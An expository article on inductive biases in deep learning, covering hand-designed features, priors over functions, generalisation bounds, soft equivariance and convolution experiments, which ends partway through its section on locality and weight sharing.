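# Inductive biases in deep learning: the human choices built into architectures and training

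## The move from designed features to designed learning systems

Machine learning programs derive their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote for the task. Deep learning, the branch that uses neural networks with many layers, underlies most current image recognition, speech recognition and machine translation, and all large language models. An inductive bias is anything other than the training data that makes a learner prefer one solution over another that fits the data equally well. In a deep network, inductive biases come from the architecture (the fixed pattern of layers and connections), the initial weights, and the procedure that adjusts those weights. Engineers make most of these choices before training starts, and researchers disagree about how much human knowledge those choices reflect.

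### Features that people wrote

Until about 2012, a typical image-recognition system had two parts. A feature extractor computed a list of numbers from the pixels by fixed rules, and a classifier then learned from labelled examples which lists went with which category. The extractor was harder to build. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) recall in a review article on deep learning that it took careful engineering and considerable knowledge of the domain. The classifier could be as simple as a linear one, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products, and assigns the image to a category if the sum exceeds a threshold.

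A hand-designed feature is a quantity computed by rules a person wrote. For a time series, it might be the mean or the energy in a frequency band. For a text, it might be the count of a word, discounted if the word is also common in other texts. *Machine learning and deep learning* (2021) lists these and many more, and describes extracting them as slow, laborious and inflexible. In computer vision, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), papers that invented a new set of feature functions and showed that it improved results were a genre of their own. Two of the best-known sets were SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform, 2004) and HOG (histograms of oriented gradients, 2005).

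SIFT shows how much judgement went into designing one feature. The method first finds distinctive points in an image and assigns each a scale and an orientation. Around each point it takes a 16-by-16 grid of samples and computes the gradient at every sample, meaning the direction and steepness of the change in brightness. It divides the grid into 16 blocks, four by four, and in each block adds up how much gradient points in each of eight directions, which gives 128 numbers in total. It then scales this list to unit length to cancel changes in contrast, caps every entry at 0.2 to limit the effect of uneven lighting, and scales the list again. The designer of SIFT chose both the value 0.2 and the four-by-four layout by experiment. In the layout trials, a single block discriminated poorly and finer layouts sometimes made matching worse. Each step reflects a belief about what is irrelevant to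 recognising an object, such as the brightness of the scene or a small shift in position.

Without such processing, a linear classifier is unlikely to succeed. LeCun and colleagues give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have very different pixel values, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background may have nearly identical ones. A good feature extractor has to respond to the small differences between dog and wolf and ignore the large differences between poses.

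### Features that a network learns

A neural network does both jobs with one kind of part, the layer. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below and computes a new list:

$$\mathbf{h}^{(l)} = f\left(\mathbf{W}^{(l)}\mathbf{h}^{(l-1)} + \mathbf{b}^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}^{(l-1)}$ is the incoming list, $\mathbf{W}^{(l)}$ is a table of weights, $\mathbf{b}^{(l)}$ is a list of offsets, and $f$ is a non-linear function applied to each entry separately. $f$ has usually been the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without $f$, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. In a fully connected network, every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the previous layer, so the engineer fixes no entries of $\mathbf{W}^{(l)}$ at zero.

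Training sets the weights. The engineer chooses a loss, which is a number measuring how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, for instance the average squared difference. For each weight $w$, the training program computes how much the loss $L$ would rise if $w$ rose slightly, and moves $w$ the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

In gradient descent, the learning rate $\eta$ controls the size of each step. The program computes all the derivatives efficiently through backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards from the output layer to the input. In practice, it estimates the derivatives from a few examples at a time, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent. Engineers then measure the error on a test set that was not used in training.

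In networks for images, the first layer typically learns to respond to edges at particular angles and positions, the next layer to arrangements of edges, and higher layers to parts of objects. The program contains no description of edges or these other features. Saying that a network learns its features means that they result from the weight updates and that nobody specified them.

The result that persuaded much of the field came in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to sort photographs into a thousand categories. A convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had a top-5 error of 15.3%, meaning that its five best guesses left out the right category for that share of the test images. The runner-up's error was 26.2%. *In deep learning, architecture engineering is the new feature engineering* (2016), by Stephen Merity (writing as Smerity), calls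 the improvement "staggeringly large". It also points out that the filters the network learned in its first layer look very much like Gabor filters, which engineers had long written by hand to detect edges and textures.

LeCun and colleagues concluded more generally that layers of features "are not designed by human engineers", and they expected further successes because deep learning needs "very little engineering by hand". The first claim is right about the features, but the contest compared whole systems, so it does not show how much of the gain came from learning the features and how much from the convolutional architecture. They also wrote in the same review that convolutional networks rest on four ideas (local connections, shared weights, pooling and many layers) that exploit known properties of natural signals. People built those properties into the networks. *Deep Learning for AI*,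 the later Turing lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, describes their own tradition as one that implements learning by "hand-designing or evolving rules" for changing the connections. So the leading advocates of learned features never held that the learning system designs everything.

### Why every learner needs a bias

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. He also showed that a learner without such a bias cannot do better than memorisation. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (Ting, 2025), a review for astronomers, repeats both the definition and the result.

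One can check this by counting. A function with three binary inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and one binary output has eight possible input combinations. The output for each can be 0 or 1, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible functions. Suppose a learner has seen five of the eight combinations.

| $a\,b\,c$ | Output in the data | Rule "copy $a$" | Rule "take the majority" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
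| 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | unseen | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | unseen | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | unseen | 1 | 1 |

The five examples eliminate 248 functions. Eight remain, one for every way of filling in the three unseen rows. On any unseen row, four of the eight give 0 and four give 1, so a learner that treats them all alike has no reason to predict either value. Even after seven examples, two functions remain, and they give different values for the eighth row. With realistic inputs, almost all cases are unseen, since even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take about $10^{236}$ different forms.

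If the learner assumes that the function depends on a single input, "copy $a$" is the only candidate left, and it determines the output for all three unseen rows. If the learner instead assumes that the order of the inputs makes no difference, only 16 of the 256 functions are possible, and the data leave two of them. Both give 1 for the input 0 1 1 and 0 for 1 0 0, the opposite of "copy $a$" in each case, but they disagree about 1 1 1. Both learners fit the data perfectly, so the data cannot show which is right.

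The order-blind assumption is a hard bias because it makes some functions impossible to represent, whereas a soft bias would rank functions without excluding any. In a 1995 survey, Gordon and desJardins made a related distinction between representational bias, which fixes the functions a learner can express, and procedural bias, which affects the order in which the learner searches through them. In a deep network, the architecture mostly supplies representational bias, and the training procedure mostly supplies procedural bias.

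A bias helps when it matches the problem. The order-blind learner needs fewer examples than a learner that considers all 256 functions if the true rule is the majority rule, but it can never learn the rule "copy $a$". Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, describe this as trading flexibility for better sample complexity, which is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error. They also suggest that methods with a lot of built-in structure were valuable when data and computing were expensive, and that once both became cheap it was rational to give up some efficiency for flexibility.

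### The argument that human design has moved

If every learner needs a bias and engineers no longer write feature detectors, the bias must come from somewhere else. Smerity located it in the architecture, arguing that anyone who forces an architectural decision the model could not have learned is "essentially hard coding a feature". A convolutional network, for example, combines only neighbouring pixels in its early layers and applies the same weights at every position, and training cannot change either constraint.

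His example of where this goes wrong is a screen from the video game *Dota 2*, with a small map in one corner, rows of numbers along the edges and a view of the game world in the middle. The architecture applies one set of filters to the whole screen, even though filters that suit the map will probably be the wrong size for the view, and filters that suit the numbers are of little use nearly everywhere else. An engineer could start from a fully connected layer and let training drive the weights between distant pixels to zero, but that would take far more data. Adding a penalty that favours zeros would speed this up, though the penalty is another piece of outside knowledge.

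Smerity conceded that designing architectures is more general than designing features, but he thought most architectures of the time were as task-specific as features had been. The second point is less true now, because engineers use the transformer, an architecture first built for translation, on text, images and sound.

Designing an architecture resembles designing features, but the designer's choices determine less of the result. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) prints a short program for LeNet, an early convolutional network. The programmer chooses two convolutional layers with 20 and 50 five-by-five filters, pooling that keeps the largest value in every two-by-two block, and a fully connected layer of 500 units before the ten outputs. These choices are similar to the four-by-four layout, eight directions and cap of 0.2 in SIFT, and engineers arrive at them in much the same way,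 by trial and error. But the numbers in SIFT completely determine each feature, whereas the LeNet program leaves 1,256,080 weights and offsets to be set by training. The textbook concludes only that some of the time that used to go into features now goes into architectures.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a broader version of the case in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He was replying to Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which held that general methods with more computation keep beating built-in knowledge. Brooks began with convolution, which people designed specifically to handle objects that can appear anywhere in the frame. He thought that making a network learn to do this from scratch would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude.

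Brooks then turned to labelled data. A network for autonomous driving had read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks blamed the lack of colour constancy, the human ability to see a surface as red under very different lighting, since a person knows that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. He offered no experiment to test this explanation against others, but his main point doesn't depend on it. If engineers respond to the failure with a huge labelled training set, the people who prepare the labels are putting in knowledge just as surely as an engineer who builds a colour-correction stage. He argued that the same is true of the people who choose a particular network and training regime for each problem. He called it "sleight of hand" to say that AI then succeeds without humans in the loop.

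The point about labels has broader implications than anything in Smerity's essay, but it concerns training data rather than inductive bias. A network with no useful bias could still receive a great deal of human knowledge through labels, so a list of biases will always understate the human contribution to a system that learned from labelled examples.

In a 2025 essay on humanoid robots, Brooks extended the argument to the stages before the network. Speech recognisers usually do not receive the plain microphone signal. Engineers first boost the high frequencies that help to identify consonants, cut the signal into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds, and convert each frame into energies in frequency bands, using techniques originally used to carry intelligible speech over telephone networks. Those energies are hand-designed features. For language models, he cites the tokeniser, which divides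 English text into some 50,000 words and word fragments, and the transformer itself. The tokeniser is a weaker example, because people supply only the scheme and a program picks the fragments from statistics of the text. Brooks also acknowledged that speech systems dropped their explicit models of phonemes, and that image systems dropped line finding, shape, shading and colour constancy. He thinks that leaving as much as possible to learning was critical to the success of both.

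In *The Death of Feature Engineering is Greatly Exaggerated* (2021), Pete Warden, an engineer who helps product teams deploy models, observed that the "raw" pixels in an image data set have already been through hand-designed processing, which few researchers look for. A camera sensor records colours in a mosaic, and software has to interpolate a regular grid from it, correct the white balance, and apply a gamma curve that assigns more of the available codes to dark tones, where human eyes are most sensitive. Engineers developed these steps for human viewers, and Warden suspects that networks benefit from them for similar reasons.

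Warden describes one project in which learning replaced a designed feature and another in which a designed feature helped. In the first, a team fed a gesture recogniser with orientation estimates that the motion sensor computed internally. When a parts shortage forced the team to change sensors, the new estimates were poor, and the team recovered much of the lost accuracy by giving the network the unprocessed acceleration and rotation readings. In the second, also a gesture project, Warden wrote code to reconstruct the path of a hand-held wand from the readings, at first only to check the data by eye. He then found that feeding the reconstructed path to the model improved its accuracy. He gives no figures for either case, so they show that designed features can still help in a product, but not how often they do.

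Some researchers welcome human design in deep learning. Battaglia and colleagues want engineers to build in more structure deliberately, and propose a type of network that operates on graphs of objects and relations. They reject the choice between hand-engineering and end-to-end learning (training one system from raw input to final output) as a false one, comparing it to asking whether an animal is the product of nature or nurture. Ting likewise recommends building physical symmetries and conservation laws into the architecture. A neural network's architecture encodes assumptions about the data, as does an astronomer's choice to fit a power law, but the architecture's assumptions are harder to identify.

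Battaglia and colleagues also widen the list of places where bias enters. A fully connected layer carries very little bias about how its inputs relate. A convolutional layer has a built-in assumption that nearby inputs belong together, and a recurrent layer, which processes a sequence step by step, has one that order matters. Beyond layer types, they name the non-linear function in each layer, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (switching off random units during training), normalisation of the numbers passing between layers, data augmentation (adding altered copies of the examples), the order in which the examples arrive, and the optimiser. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) adds the starting weights. Most of these look like technical settings, and it is not obvious that choosing one expresses a belief about the world.

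### Three claims inside the argument

The relocation argument runs together three claims that need different evidence.

Mitchell's argument implies that any learner needs some bias to predict cases outside its training data. It implies very little else, because the bias may be only a mild preference that rules out no function, and the argument's counting is the same whether an engineer, a search program or chance supplied the bias.

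The claim that people supply the bias describes how engineers happen to build networks, and it could stop being true as their methods change. Smerity already knew of exceptions in 2016. One group had used automatic search to test more than ten thousand recurrent architectures. Another, at Google DeepMind, had used an evolutionary method on small data sets to turn a fully connected layer into something close to a convolutional one. People wrote both search procedures, and it is debatable whether writing a search counts as supplying the bias it finds.

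The boldest claim is that the amount of human knowledge in these systems has not fallen. Brooks comes close to it when he says that labelling is "just as much building knowledge in" as designing a colour stage would be. Nobody in the debate proposes a unit of measurement, and hours of engineering, the number of choices, and the share of possible functions that the choices exclude would all give different answers. On the face of it, the assumption that nearby pixels belong together contains much less knowledge than a theory of shading or an inventory of phonemes, and it now serves for every category of object at once. This suggests that the amount has fallen for these tasks, unless labels and signal processing make up the difference. It might be more useful to measure how much accuracy a network loses when engineers remove a choice, and how much extra data it needs to recover that accuracy.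 Later sections use such experiments, along with theorems, to test whether people still supply the bias and whether they put in less knowledge than they used to.

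## How a design choice acts as a prior

A prior is a learner's weighting of possible functions before it sees any data. When engineers design a neural network, they choose an architecture and a distribution from which to draw random weights. Together these choices imply a prior over functions, though engineers rarely write it down and usually nobody can tell what it is by reading the code.

### From weights to functions

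In a very small network, we can count how many weight settings produce each function. Suppose a single unit receives the three binary inputs from the table in the previous section and outputs 1 if $w_1a + w_2b + w_3c$ exceeds a threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1 and $t$ is 0.5 or 1.5, with all values equally likely. There are 54 settings, but they compute only 27 of the 256 possible functions. More than half of the settings (28) compute the function that always outputs 0, and each of the other 26 functions comes from exactly one setting. An even distribution over settings therefore gives a very uneven distribution over functions, with zero probability for 229 of them.

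In general, the prior probability of a function is the total probability of the weight settings that compute it:

$$P(f) = \sum_{w\,:\,f_w = f} p(w)$$

With continuous weights the sum becomes an integral. Bayes' rule then says how data change these probabilities. If the learner accepts only functions that fit the training set $S$ perfectly, the rule is simple:

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g \text{ fits } S} P(g)}$$

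The data rule out some functions without changing the relative weights of those that remain. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes this as the bias in the prior carrying over to the posterior, the distribution after the data are taken into account.

In the small network, two settings fit the five training rows. One computes "copy $a$" (weights 1, 0, 0 and threshold 0.5) and the other computes the majority rule (weights 1, 1, 1 and threshold 1.5). They are equally likely, so the learner gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the unseen input 0 1 1. Now suppose the engineer keeps the same data and changes only the distribution of the weights, so that 0 has probability 1/2 and −1 and 1 have 1/4 each. The weights for "copy $a$" now have probability 1/16 and those for the majority rule 1/64. This makes "copy $a$" four times as likely as the majority rule, so the learner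 predicts 0 for the unseen input with 80% probability. If the engineer instead changes the architecture by fixing the threshold at 1.5, again with the same data, only the majority rule fits and the prediction is 1.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, distinguish two properties of such a prior. Its support is the range of data sets to which it assigns any probability, and its inductive bias is how it distributes probability among them. A straight-line model concentrates probability on few data sets. A very large fully connected network covers many, but because the probabilities must add up to one, it may assign little to any realistic set of images. They suggest that a convolutional network does better on images because it has wide support and still assigns a large share of the probability to image-like problems.

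The distinction helps explain why networks that classify photographs well can also fit the same photographs with random labels, a result that had puzzled many researchers. Wilson and Izmailov reproduced this with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a prior directly on functions. It fitted random labels perfectly and still generalised when trained on the correct labels. A model's support can include functions that fit noise even if its prior gives them very little weight.

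### Hard and soft biases

A hard bias sets $P(f)$ to zero for some functions, and a soft bias only makes some smaller than others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that soft biases are usually the better choice, and illustrates them with a polynomial $f(x,w) = \sum_{j=0}^{J} w_j x^j$. The traditional way to avoid overfitting a small data set is to keep the order $J$ low, which is a hard bias. Wilson makes $J$ large and penalises the higher coefficients more:

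$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\log p(y \mid f(x,w)) + \sum_{j=0}^{J} \gamma^{j} w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

The first term measures how badly the curve fits the data. With $\gamma = 2$, a coefficient on $x^{15}$ is penalised 32,768 times as much as a constant term of the same size, so the fit uses high powers only if they reduce the first term by more than they add to the penalty. The penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on each coefficient with variance $1/(2\gamma^j)$. Weight decay, which penalises all weights alike, corresponds to a Gaussian prior with equal variances.

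Wilson compared a penalised 15th-order polynomial with ordinary polynomials of order 2 and 15 on three regression problems of varying complexity, averaging over 100 fits. At every training-set size, from few points to many, the penalised model did as well as or better than both the rigid order-2 model and the flexible order-15 model. A 150th-order version followed simple structured data sensibly and could also fit pure noise exactly, so a polynomial can show the behaviour that seemed mysterious in neural networks.

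A preference for low powers suits these one-dimensional curves. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that the same preference is disastrous for the staircase function $10\lfloor x/10 \rfloor$, which most people would also call simple. A person still chose the order of preference in Wilson's example, but a wrong choice does less harm than it would with a hard limit, because enough data can override a preference.

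### How prior weight limits the error

A theorem connects prior weight to generalisation. Let $\hat R(h)$ be the average loss of a function $h$ on $n$ independent training examples, and $R(h)$ its expected loss on new examples from the same source, with losses between 0 and 1. Fix a prior $P$ over a countable set of functions before looking at the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the set satisfies

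$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

where the logarithms are natural. For one function chosen in advance, a standard inequality by Hoeffding says that the true risk exceeds the training risk by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. The proof allows each function a failure probability of $P(h)\,\delta$ and solves $e^{-2nt^2} = P(h)\,\delta$ for $t$, which gives the square root. The prior weights sum to at most one, so the chance that the guarantee fails for any function at all is at most $\delta$. It therefore covers whichever function training finds.

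With $n = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the two logarithms are 138.6 and 4.6 for a solution with prior weight $2^{-200}$. Dividing their sum by 100,000 and taking the square root gives a gap of at most about 0.04. For a solution with weight $2^{-16000}$, the first logarithm is 11,090 and the gap could be as large as 0.33. A classifier with 5% training error would have a guaranteed true error below 9% in the first case and below 39% in the second.

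A weight of $2^{-k}$ corresponds to a description $k$ bits long, and 16,000 bits is a two-kilobyte file. Storing the 1,256,080 parameters of LeNet from the previous section at 32 bits each would take 40 million bits. The formula would then give a gap of 16.7, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. To get a useful guarantee for a large network, researchers have to compress the trained network and choose a prior that favours short files. Wilson cites one such result, which shows with at least 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

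The theorem itself gives no advantage to simpler functions, as an example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows. The inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, and the data are $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$. The obvious guess, $f(x)=x$, fits the data, and so does $f(x)=x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, which gives 9 for the input 0. The first function belongs to the family $a_1x + a_0$ and the second to the family $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$, each of which has 361 members. A prior spread evenly over either family in advance would give the same bound for the member that fits.

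Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, make a related criticism of recent explanations of deep learning. Classical theory proves that small classes of functions generalise reliably, whereas the newer explanations treat the simplicity of an individual function as a reason to expect good predictions. Sterkenburg et al. call this a substantive and unargued assumption. The bound above does not justify it, because the bound only indicates how far to trust a function that had high prior weight and then fitted the data. Whether functions with short descriptions will fit real data is an empirical question that the bound does not settle.

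### Turning a constraint into a preference

*Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints* (Finzi, Benton and Wilson, 2021) softens a limit that engineers build into real architectures, much as Wilson's polynomial softens a limit on order. An equivariant network's output shifts or rotates with its input. Engineers usually enforce this by allowing only weight matrices with the right symmetry, which rules out every function that isn't equivariant. Wind slightly breaks a pendulum's rotational symmetry, and a strictly equivariant network then cannot represent the pendulum's motion.

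A residual pathway prior replaces each such layer with the sum $A(x) + B(x)$, where $A$ obeys the constraint and $B$ is an ordinary unconstrained layer. Both have Gaussian priors on their weights, but the prior on $A$ is much wider, with a variance of 100,000 in the main experiments compared with 1 for $B$. Training therefore penalizes the weights of $B$ far more strongly and uses $B$ mostly to fit what $A$ cannot.

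Finzi and colleagues tried this on two physics problems, involving moments of inertia and a double pendulum. When the symmetry was exact, the softened network matched the strict one. When they partly broke the symmetry, for instance by adding wind, the softened network beat both the strict network and a plain fully connected one. When they imposed a symmetry that the data did not have, the strict network failed and the softened one did as well as the fully connected network.

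They also softened convolution and tested it on photographs and on four small tables of measurements, arranging each table's columns in a grid like pixels.

| Network | CIFAR-10 error (%) | Energy | Fertility | Pendulum | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 37.61 | 0.39 | 0.049 | 4.65 | 0.66 |
| Softened convolution | 12.62 | 0.73 | 0.060 | 4.25 | 0.69 |
| Convolution | 12.03 | 1.34 | 0.076 | 4.63 | 0.79 |

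The last four columns give mean squared error. On photographs, the preference provides nearly all the benefit of the constraint. On the tables, the network with the preference usually scores between the other two, although for Energy and Pendulum the difference between its score and the fully connected network's is smaller than the spread across ten runs.

The method is a little less safe than Finzi and colleagues say. When predicting the motion of a simulated four-legged robot, their network had an error of 20% after 100 steps, compared with 16% for a fully connected network. The method also made training unstable for a simulated humanoid. A person must specify the symmetry first, too. For the robots, that meant identifying each input as a velocity, joint angle or other quantity, which Finzi and colleagues admit is error-prone.

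A hard constraint can also make a network exactly equivariant, which a preference may not. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares a network constrained to be equivariant with an unconstrained one trained on transformed copies of the data. The unconstrained network matched the constrained one on the task but never became exactly equivariant.

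### No free lunch, and compressible data

In 1996 David Wolpert proved that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible two-category problems. The table in the previous section was a small case of this. In another version of this "no free lunch" theorem, every learner does badly on some task at which another learner succeeds. People have often cited these theorems to argue that each problem needs its own specially designed bias.

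Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, reply that the average is over the wrong problems. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Among all strings of a given length, at most about one in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string, so an average over all labellings is in effect an average over noise. They used trained networks to compress the labels of real image and tabular datasets, and saved far more space than would be plausible if the labels were random.

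If real problems share this property, one preference for short descriptions could serve many of them. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues converted tables of data from unrelated fields, such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and trained a small convolutional network on them. The network generalised well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated, and a bound based on compressed size accounted for most of its performance. They also found that the language model GPT-3 assigns exponentially lower probability to number sequences that take longer arithmetic expressions to generate, and that even untrained language models favour simple sequences.

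Goldblum and colleagues then asked whether people need to choose a different model for each amount of data. GoogLeNet, a fairly small convolutional network, did better than a large vision transformer on small image collections, but the transformer did better on ImageNet. A weighted mixture of the two, with a penalty for relying on the transformer, performed well on both. Even choosing among 100 million candidate models by their accuracy on 20,000 held-out examples carries little risk of overfitting. They put the gap between the chosen model's held-out accuracy and its accuracy on new data below 3.4 percentage points with 99% probability, and the formula above gives 2.4.

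The no-free-lunch theorems are therefore not an argument for tailored design, but such design can still be worthwhile. Goldblum and colleagues find that fully connected networks can also compress real labels, yet in the table above the fully connected network makes three times as many errors on photographs as the convolutional one. A general preference for simplicity seems to make learning possible on a wide range of problems, while knowledge of a particular kind of data reduces the number of examples needed. The convolutional network did well on advertising tables, but this does not show that it was the best choice for them, and it had the largest error on three of the four tabular datasets above.

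Ebtekar and colleagues accept the evidence about compressible data but ask what the complexity is relative to, and why it should be low. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Wilson answers that translating between languages adds only kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of data. That is fair for large language models, but in the worked example two kilobytes were enough to raise the possible gap to 0.33. Past success does not justify expecting low complexity either, because Ebtekar and colleagues prove that if all sequences of problems are equally likely, the problems already solved give no information about the next one. They propose favouring programs that are short given all the information already available. In their framework, an engineer can pass that information on to a system but cannot create more of it.

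### Where the word "prior" is exact

A Bayesian neural network has a prior in the literal sense. The engineer chooses a distribution over weights and updates it on the training data using Bayes' rule. The prediction is an average over all weight settings, in proportion to their updated probability. Guess and check, a procedure that draws weights at random until a setting fits the training data, also has a literal prior, which is the distribution it draws from. The setting it finds is one draw from the posterior.

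Wilson and Izmailov treat ordinary training as a rough form of Bayesian inference that uses only the single most probable setting of the model's parameters. That description suits a loss with an explicit penalty. Without a penalty, many settings may fit the data equally well, and the starting point, the learning rate and the number of examples per step can affect which one gradient descent reaches.

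Under Bayes' rule, if two functions both fit the data, their relative probability is $P(f)/P(g)$ whatever the data are. In the small network with the uneven weights, "copy $a$" stays four times as probable as the majority rule until an example contradicts one of them. So a training procedure has an exact prior over functions only if, over many random starts, it finds any two functions in the same ratio on every data set that both fit. There is no general reason for this to hold exactly, because the optimiser's path depends on the data.

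Training with stochastic gradient descent may approximate randomly sampling weights that fit the training data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard (2020) compared how often gradient descent found particular functions with an estimate of their probability under such sampling. The two correlated strongly, and the remaining differences depended on the optimiser's settings. Mingard concludes that the way weights map to functions, more than any special property of gradient descent, explains why networks generalise.

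Direct comparisons of gradient descent with guess and check have given conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues found that the two generalised about equally well, but Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in that experiment and found guess and check worse, especially in wide networks. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues studied a simplified problem in which a product of weight matrices has to reconstruct a table of numbers from incomplete measurements. They proved that as the matrices get wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one setting of the weights and ignoring the data. In the linear case, adding layers improves guess and check until it is perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments, so in the wide case the optimiser supplies a bias that the distribution over weights lacks.

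Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a result more favourable to the prior for networks of ReLU units. Suppose a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can explain the data, and someone picks at random among all the weight settings of a larger network, of width $W$ and depth $D$, that fit the data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error is at most on the order of $wdWD/n$, even though the larger network has about $W^2D$ weights. The larger network can reproduce the small one in very many ways, so good solutions take up much of the space of fitting weights. This does not conflict with the width result of Alexander and colleagues, which covers other activations, including linear and tanh units. How much of the bias is already in the prior therefore depends on the architecture.

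A hard constraint rules out some functions entirely, since no optimiser can find a function that the network cannot represent, but it also affects the route that training takes. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) relaxes an equivariance constraint during training and restores it before use. The resulting networks match or outperform ones that obeyed the constraint throughout. Both kinds of network can ultimately represent the same set of functions, so any gain from relaxing the constraint comes from how training searched that set.

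## Convolution, locality and weight sharing

A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer with two hard constraints. Under locality, each output unit receives input only from a small patch of the image. Under weight sharing, the units at every position use the same weights. For a colour image and patches of three by three pixels, the output at row $i$ and column $j$ in channel $c$ is

$$h_{i,j,c} = f\left(b_c + \sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1}\sum_{k=1}^{3} w_{u,v,k,c}\; x_{i+u,\,j+v,\,k}\right)$$

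Here $x_{i,j,k}$ is the brightness of colour $k$ at a pixel, $b_c$ is an offset and $f$ is the non-linear function. The 27 weights for one value of $c$ make up a filter, and that filter's outputs at all positions make up a channel. The weights have no index for $i$ or $j$, so the layer applies the same filter everywhere. If the image shifts by one pixel, so does the output, except at the edges. Engineers often add pooling, which replaces each block of neighbouring outputs with their maximum or average.

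The idea came from biology. Around 1960 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at a particular angle in one small part of the visual field. Other cells respond to the same edge anywhere in a somewhat larger area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a network that alternates layers modelled on these two kinds of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network with local, shared weights to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, call locality and weight sharing "hand-designed" and trace them to analogies with the visual cortex, studies of natural images, and engineering improvements.

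Locality and weight sharing remove nearly all the weights. A layer that turns a 32-by-32 colour image into 64 channels of the same size has 3,072 inputs and 65,536 outputs. The weight counts below exclude offsets.

| Type of layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3,072 × 65,536 | 201,326,592 |
| Local 3×3 patches, separate weights | 27 × 65,536 | 1,769,472 |
| Local 3×3 patches, shared weights | 27 × 64 | 1,728 |

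Locality reduces the number of weights by a factor of 114, and sharing reduces it by a further factor of 1,024. From these factors alone, one might expect sharing to matter more.

### Separating locality from sharing

In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) tested locality and weight sharing separately. Neyshabur started with a deep network of eight convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, then built a locally connected version, with the same connections but separate weights at each position, and a fully connected version. Neyshabur also built both versions of a shallow network with a single convolutional layer. The table shows the percentage of test images each network classified correctly. An epoch is one pass through the training images, CIFAR-100 is a counterpart of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, and SVHN consists of photographed house numbers.

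| Network | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10, 400 epochs | CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs | CIFAR-100, 400 epochs | SVHN, 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, convolutional | 1.45 | 88.84 | 89.79 | 63.73 | 95.65 |
| Deep, locally connected | 3.42 | 86.13 | 86.07 | 58.58 | 95.71 |
| Deep, fully connected | 256 | 64.78 | 63.62 | 36.61 | 92.52 |
| Shallow, convolutional | 138 | 84.14 | 87.05 | 59.48 | 92.34 |
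| Shallow, locally connected | 147 | 81.52 | 85.86 | 56.64 | 92.51 |
| Shallow, fully connected | 256 | 72.77 | 78.63 | 47.72 | 88.64 |

In the deep network, removing weight sharing lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7 points after 400 epochs, and removing locality as well lowers it by another 21.4. On CIFAR-100 the drops are about 5 and 22 points, and on SVHN sharing makes almost no difference. Most of the gain over the fully connected network therefore comes from locality, which also removes most of the weights in this experiment. Depth helps the convolutional network, but the fully connected network is 8 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with the deep design than with the shallow one.

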